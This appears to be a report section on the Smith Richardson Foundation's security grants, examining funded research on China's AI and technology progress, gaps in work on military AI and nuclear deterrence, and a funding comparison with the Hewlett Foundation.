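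Carnegie, Brookings and the New America Foundation, which are centrist or liberal, received a total of about $856,000. The Truman National Security Project, which is close to the Democratic Party, received $50,000 for work on renewable energy in poor and war-damaged countries. More recently, the foundation has been a major donor to CNAS, giving at least $500,000 in the 2020 fiscal year. InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative research group, describes the leaders of CNAS as former Democratic officials and politicians.

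An institution's reputation is only a rough guide to what a grant paid for, so sorting grants by think tank would misclassify at least two of them. One of the foundation's 2009 grants to Carnegie supported a history of American foreign policy by Robert Kagan, a leading neoconservative. Its grants to the American Enterprise Institute included money for the project on health cooperation with Russia.

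The program's grantees vary widely by party but less in their views on America's role in the world. Hawkish views are common among Democrats as well as Republicans, and most of the think tanks on the 2009 list wanted the United States to remain the leading military power. The Cato Institute, then the best-known Washington think tank arguing for fewer alliances and military commitments, is not on the list. The Nixon Center, which was skeptical of crusading foreign policies, received $175,000, but one of its two projects was about how to sustain the US role as "key policeman" of the sea lanes around the Persian Gulf.

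## Disruptive technologies and AI: what the program says and what it has funded

The program's current priorities mention technology in only half a sentence. According to Granted AI, which reproduces the text, the foundation wants to address traditional security challenges and "new challenges, such as those posed by disruptive technologies". The text doesn't name AI or any other specific technology.

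The projects the foundation has funded are a better guide to what it wants than the program's description, which a scholar could use to justify a study of AI, quantum computing, engineered viruses or cheap drones. All the recent technology projects that can be confirmed from grantees' own acknowledgments are about China's technological progress and how the United States should respond.

### What makes a technology disruptive

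The term "disruptive technology" comes from business research, where it described cheap new products that let small firms displace established ones. Defense scholars use it more broadly. Giordano (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies in Current and Future Warfare*, applies it to any innovation that fundamentally changes what states can do and the balance of economic, political and military power. Giordano directs a center on the subject at the National Defense University, which the Pentagon runs. The foundation may use the term more narrowly than he does.

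In his account, a technology can disrupt by making a dominant weapon obsolete, as when a drone costing thousands of dollars destroys a system worth millions. It can also give a state a new kind of power. He lists AI as one of the five areas that matter most for near-future war. The others are big data, nanoengineering and quantum sensing, biotechnology, and unmanned vehicles.

AI already helps armed forces with targeting, reconnaissance and cyber defense. Giordano expects a much larger change if AI becomes a "decision partner" that predicts what an enemy will do and recommends a response faster than people can think. Commanders could then decide in seconds, but they would have less time to notice a mistake, and an enemy could try to feed the system false data.

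People often use "emerging" and "disruptive" interchangeably, but a technology is emerging if it is still under development and disruptive if it has large effects. Giordano treats emerging technologies as one kind of disruptive technology, and his examples include quantum communications and fully agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues goals with little human direction. That classification is a forecast, since many new technologies never change how anyone fights. Some of the most disruptive drones, by contrast, are built mostly from ordinary parts.

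AI safety is a separate subject from disruptive technology. A targeting system could work exactly as intended and still be very disruptive, because it would let one army strike much faster than another. A customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy is unreliable, but it doesn't affect the balance of power. The subjects overlap when a military depends on AI that might fail, such as a system that warns of missile attacks.

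### Is China catching up?

One of the foundation's earlier AI projects was *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the report, which probably dates from about 2019, Crumpler examined how far China had come toward its four strategic goals for AI. He found uneven progress but thought China's commitment to building its own capacity could make it a world-leading AI power in the coming decades. He also argued that Chinese advances could help American AI development and warned against restrictions that would hurt US innovation for little or no gain.

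The report belongs to a CSIS series on Chinese innovation policy that had general support from Smith Richardson, Microsoft, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the General Electric Foundation and the Japan External Trade Organization. There is no sign that Smith Richardson's staff chose this report or its author, and the foundation's share of the series' cost is unknown. Some of the other supporters had a commercial interest in what the report advised, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. American chipmakers, for instance, sell to China and would have welcomed advice against restrictions.

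The foundation's role is much clearer in the work of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. The foundation supported ITIF's assessment of how innovative Chinese industries are. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) draws on case studies of two leading Chinese AI companies, and on interviews and a roundtable with experts, most of them anonymous. It also compares data on research papers, patents, talent and infrastructure.

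| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 1,944 | 9,500 |
| Estimated investment in AI companies, 2014–2024 | $86 billion | $605 billion |
| Notable machine learning models, 2023 | 15 | 61 |
| Generative AI publications, as of 2023 | 12,450 | 12,030 |
| Best score on SuperCLUE, April 2024 | 73 | 79 |
| Best score on SuperCLUE, June 2024 | 77 | 81 |

The United States led on every measure in the table except the number of publications, and American work still dominated the most-cited research. ITIF nevertheless concluded that China would probably catch up, because the gap was closing. The table's best evidence of a narrowing gap is weak, because SuperCLUE tests models in Chinese, which may favor Chinese developers, and two rounds of scores two months apart are too few to show a trend.

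The investment figures may also make China look weaker than it was. ITIF cites separate research that found Chinese government venture funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, under a broad definition of AI that included robotics and data science. These funds often invested before private ones, and in poorer regions that private investors overlooked. The firms they chose looked weaker at first but grew faster than those with private backing.

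ITIF's general forecast soon looked accurate. The R1 model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek surpassed American expectations, and people called it a "Sputnik moment", according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

The report is less convincing on export controls. ITIF found that US controls on advanced technology had limited success and encouraged China to build up its own suppliers. Chinese companies trained their models on public clouds where they could, and otherwise used products such as Huawei's "AI-in-a-box". This shows the companies adapted, but ITIF's methods couldn't show how good the companies' models would have been without the controls.

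The AI study was part of a 20-month investigation of ten industries. ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024) reported that China was at the leading edge in two of the industries and not far behind in four others. ITIF expected Chinese firms to equal or surpass Western leaders within about a decade.

Scott Kennedy of CSIS reached a different conclusion in a study that Smith Richardson mostly paid for. Kennedy (2026), in *The Power of Innovation*, drew on eight years of work, including anonymous interviews with executives, engineers and officials in China, the United States and elsewhere. He asked how China's technological strengths and weaknesses affect its international power. He sorts industries by whether China has succeeded and whether its efforts have disrupted the global industry:

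| | Disruptive | Not disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Success** | Electric vehicles | Pharmaceuticals |
| **Failure** | Advanced semiconductors | Commercial aircraft |

Kennedy expects this uneven pattern to last. China has a much stronger innovation system than it had twenty years ago, but it still props up state-owned companies, allocates capital inefficiently and has weak human capital, especially in the countryside. His example is ballpoint pens. In 2015 China's premier complained that the country had to import the tips, and the government gave domestic producers more than $20 million to develop their own. A state-owned steel company announced success two years later, but imports were still growing in 2023.

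ITIF and Kennedy disagree about whether China's weak industries are at an earlier stage or have problems that won't go away. Both agree that China can innovate, so examples of impressive Chinese products don't settle the question. Advanced chips would be a better test. They are essential for AI, and China has spent heavily on them for years, but Kennedy still counts them among China's failures. If Chinese firms caught up in chips without access to the best foreign equipment, his view would be much harder to defend.

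They also give different advice. Kennedy recommends "calibrated coupling", in which the United States promotes its own technology and adjusts its dependence on China industry by industry. He thinks Washington should refine its limits on technology transfer to deal with military risks, but keep working with Chinese firms on international technical standards. In his view, the largest Chinese threats to the standards system arose only when the United States tried to shut those firms out.

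ITIF has since become more combative. Its *National Economic Power Industry Series*, which the foundation also supported, consists of 19 reports on what ITIF calls a "techno-economic-trade war" with China. The reports were published between November 2025 and November 2026 and contain nearly 200 recommendations. One calls for trade agreements that would strengthen allied industries and weaken China's, and others deal with education, regulation and drug ingredients. Because the series is about industrial strategy in general, counting all of it as AI research would be misleading. In *Without Fundamental Policy Change US Risks Losing Techno-Economic-Trade War With China* (2026), ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, says the United States must put itself on a "wartime footing" in technology, competitiveness and trade.

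The foundation funded both Kennedy's case for selective cooperation and ITIF's call for economic mobilization, which came out within months of each other. This is some evidence that the program officers don't require a particular policy conclusion. But both grantees want the United States to lead in technology, which matches the foundation's mission.

### Military use, deterrence and failure

Research on AI and security can also cover how armed forces should use AI, whether it makes nuclear war more likely, and how AI systems might fail. The confirmed projects are spread very unevenly across these questions.

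| Question | Confirmed projects |
|---|---|
| Who leads in AI and related technologies? | Crumpler; ITIF's studies of AI and of ten industries; ITIF's 2025–26 series; Kennedy |
| How should armed forces adopt AI? | None, though Kennedy has a chapter on China's military |
| Does AI destabilize deterrence? | None |
| How might AI systems fail? | None |

Kennedy's chapter is about military-civil fusion, China's policy of using commercial technology to strengthen its armed forces. He finds that the policy probably hasn't improved Chinese weapons systems very much. Commercial firms have likely contributed substantially to some technologies with both civilian and military uses, including AI, satellites, reusable rockets and drones, but distrust between the military and the companies has slowed progress. The finding is useful to American officials deciding which Chinese firms to restrict, but offers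 little help to an American commander deciding how much to rely on software.

The foundation may have funded work on AI and nuclear deterrence, but there is no confirmed project. A June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers lists it among ten funders of research on AI and nuclear war, including the Pentagon, Anthropic and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The claim is plausible but hard to check, because the commentary doesn't name a Smith Richardson project or give an amount.

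Some work that would suit the program well had other funders. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on the risk of nuclear escalation depends mainly on whether a country believes it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is confident it could has little reason to hand dangerous tasks to AI, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike might accept an unreliable automatic system because it is fast. North Korea or Pakistan would therefore be more tempted than the United States. Horowitz credits the Carnegie Corporation with supporting the article.

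Horowitz also co-leads a two-year project at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House on US-China nuclear competition and the use of AI. Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens provided the $385,000 in funding, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House receives $385,000 grant to research future nuclear landscape* (2026). That is close to the Smith Richardson program's largest grant in 2009, so the program can probably afford projects of this kind.

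Research on how AI systems fail can include more than technical questions. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a malfunction. Developers of an AI warning system would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones. Horowitz worries that officers who trusted such a system too much would be less likely to question it as Petrov did. A study of how many officers to keep on watch, and how to train them, would easily meet the program's requirement of policy relevance.

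The program may well have funded studies like these. Acknowledgments are easier to find in think-tank reports posted online than in printed books, so the search probably overrepresents think tanks such as ITIF and CSIS. The University at Albany's notice of the 2026 Strategy and Policy Fellows competition doesn't list technology as a subject, but a book on military AI could qualify under military policy or international security.

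Still, the concentration on China probably reflects more than the way the search was done, since it fits the program's stated priorities and its 2009 grant for a book on Chinese military technology.

### Why there is no total to set beside Hewlett's

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large private foundation in California, has been much more open than Smith Richardson about its budget for this field. In July 2026 it announced that it aimed to give $100 million over five years for work on emerging technology and security (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). It had announced $10 million in exploratory grants that February and planned another $10 million for the rest of the year.

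Hewlett's $100 million averages $20 million a year, more than the roughly $14 million the Smith Richardson program probably spends annually on all its subjects.

Its individual grants are also larger. Vanderbilt University (2026) received $2.5 million over two years for research on AI-driven information warfare, and the Hoover Institution received the same amount for a lab that tries to anticipate technological surprises. Each grant is more than eight times the $300,000 maximum of the program's current range. An institution can hire a team and build software with that much money, while a typical Smith Richardson grant pays for a book or a policy report.

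Hewlett also has different priorities. It wants to protect power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, reduce security risks from biotechnology and quantum computing, and help governments develop rules for new technologies. It mentions American leadership, but its announcement is mainly about threats and safeguards.

No comparable total exists for Smith Richardson. The foundation hasn't announced a budget for disruptive technologies, and none of the confirmed AI projects discloses the size of its grant. Even with those amounts, the total would depend on how much of each project was counted as AI. Suppose the foundation had given ITIF $300,000 for its study of ten industries. AI's share would be $30,000 if the money were divided evenly among the industries, but a list of grants that supported AI research would show the full $300,000.
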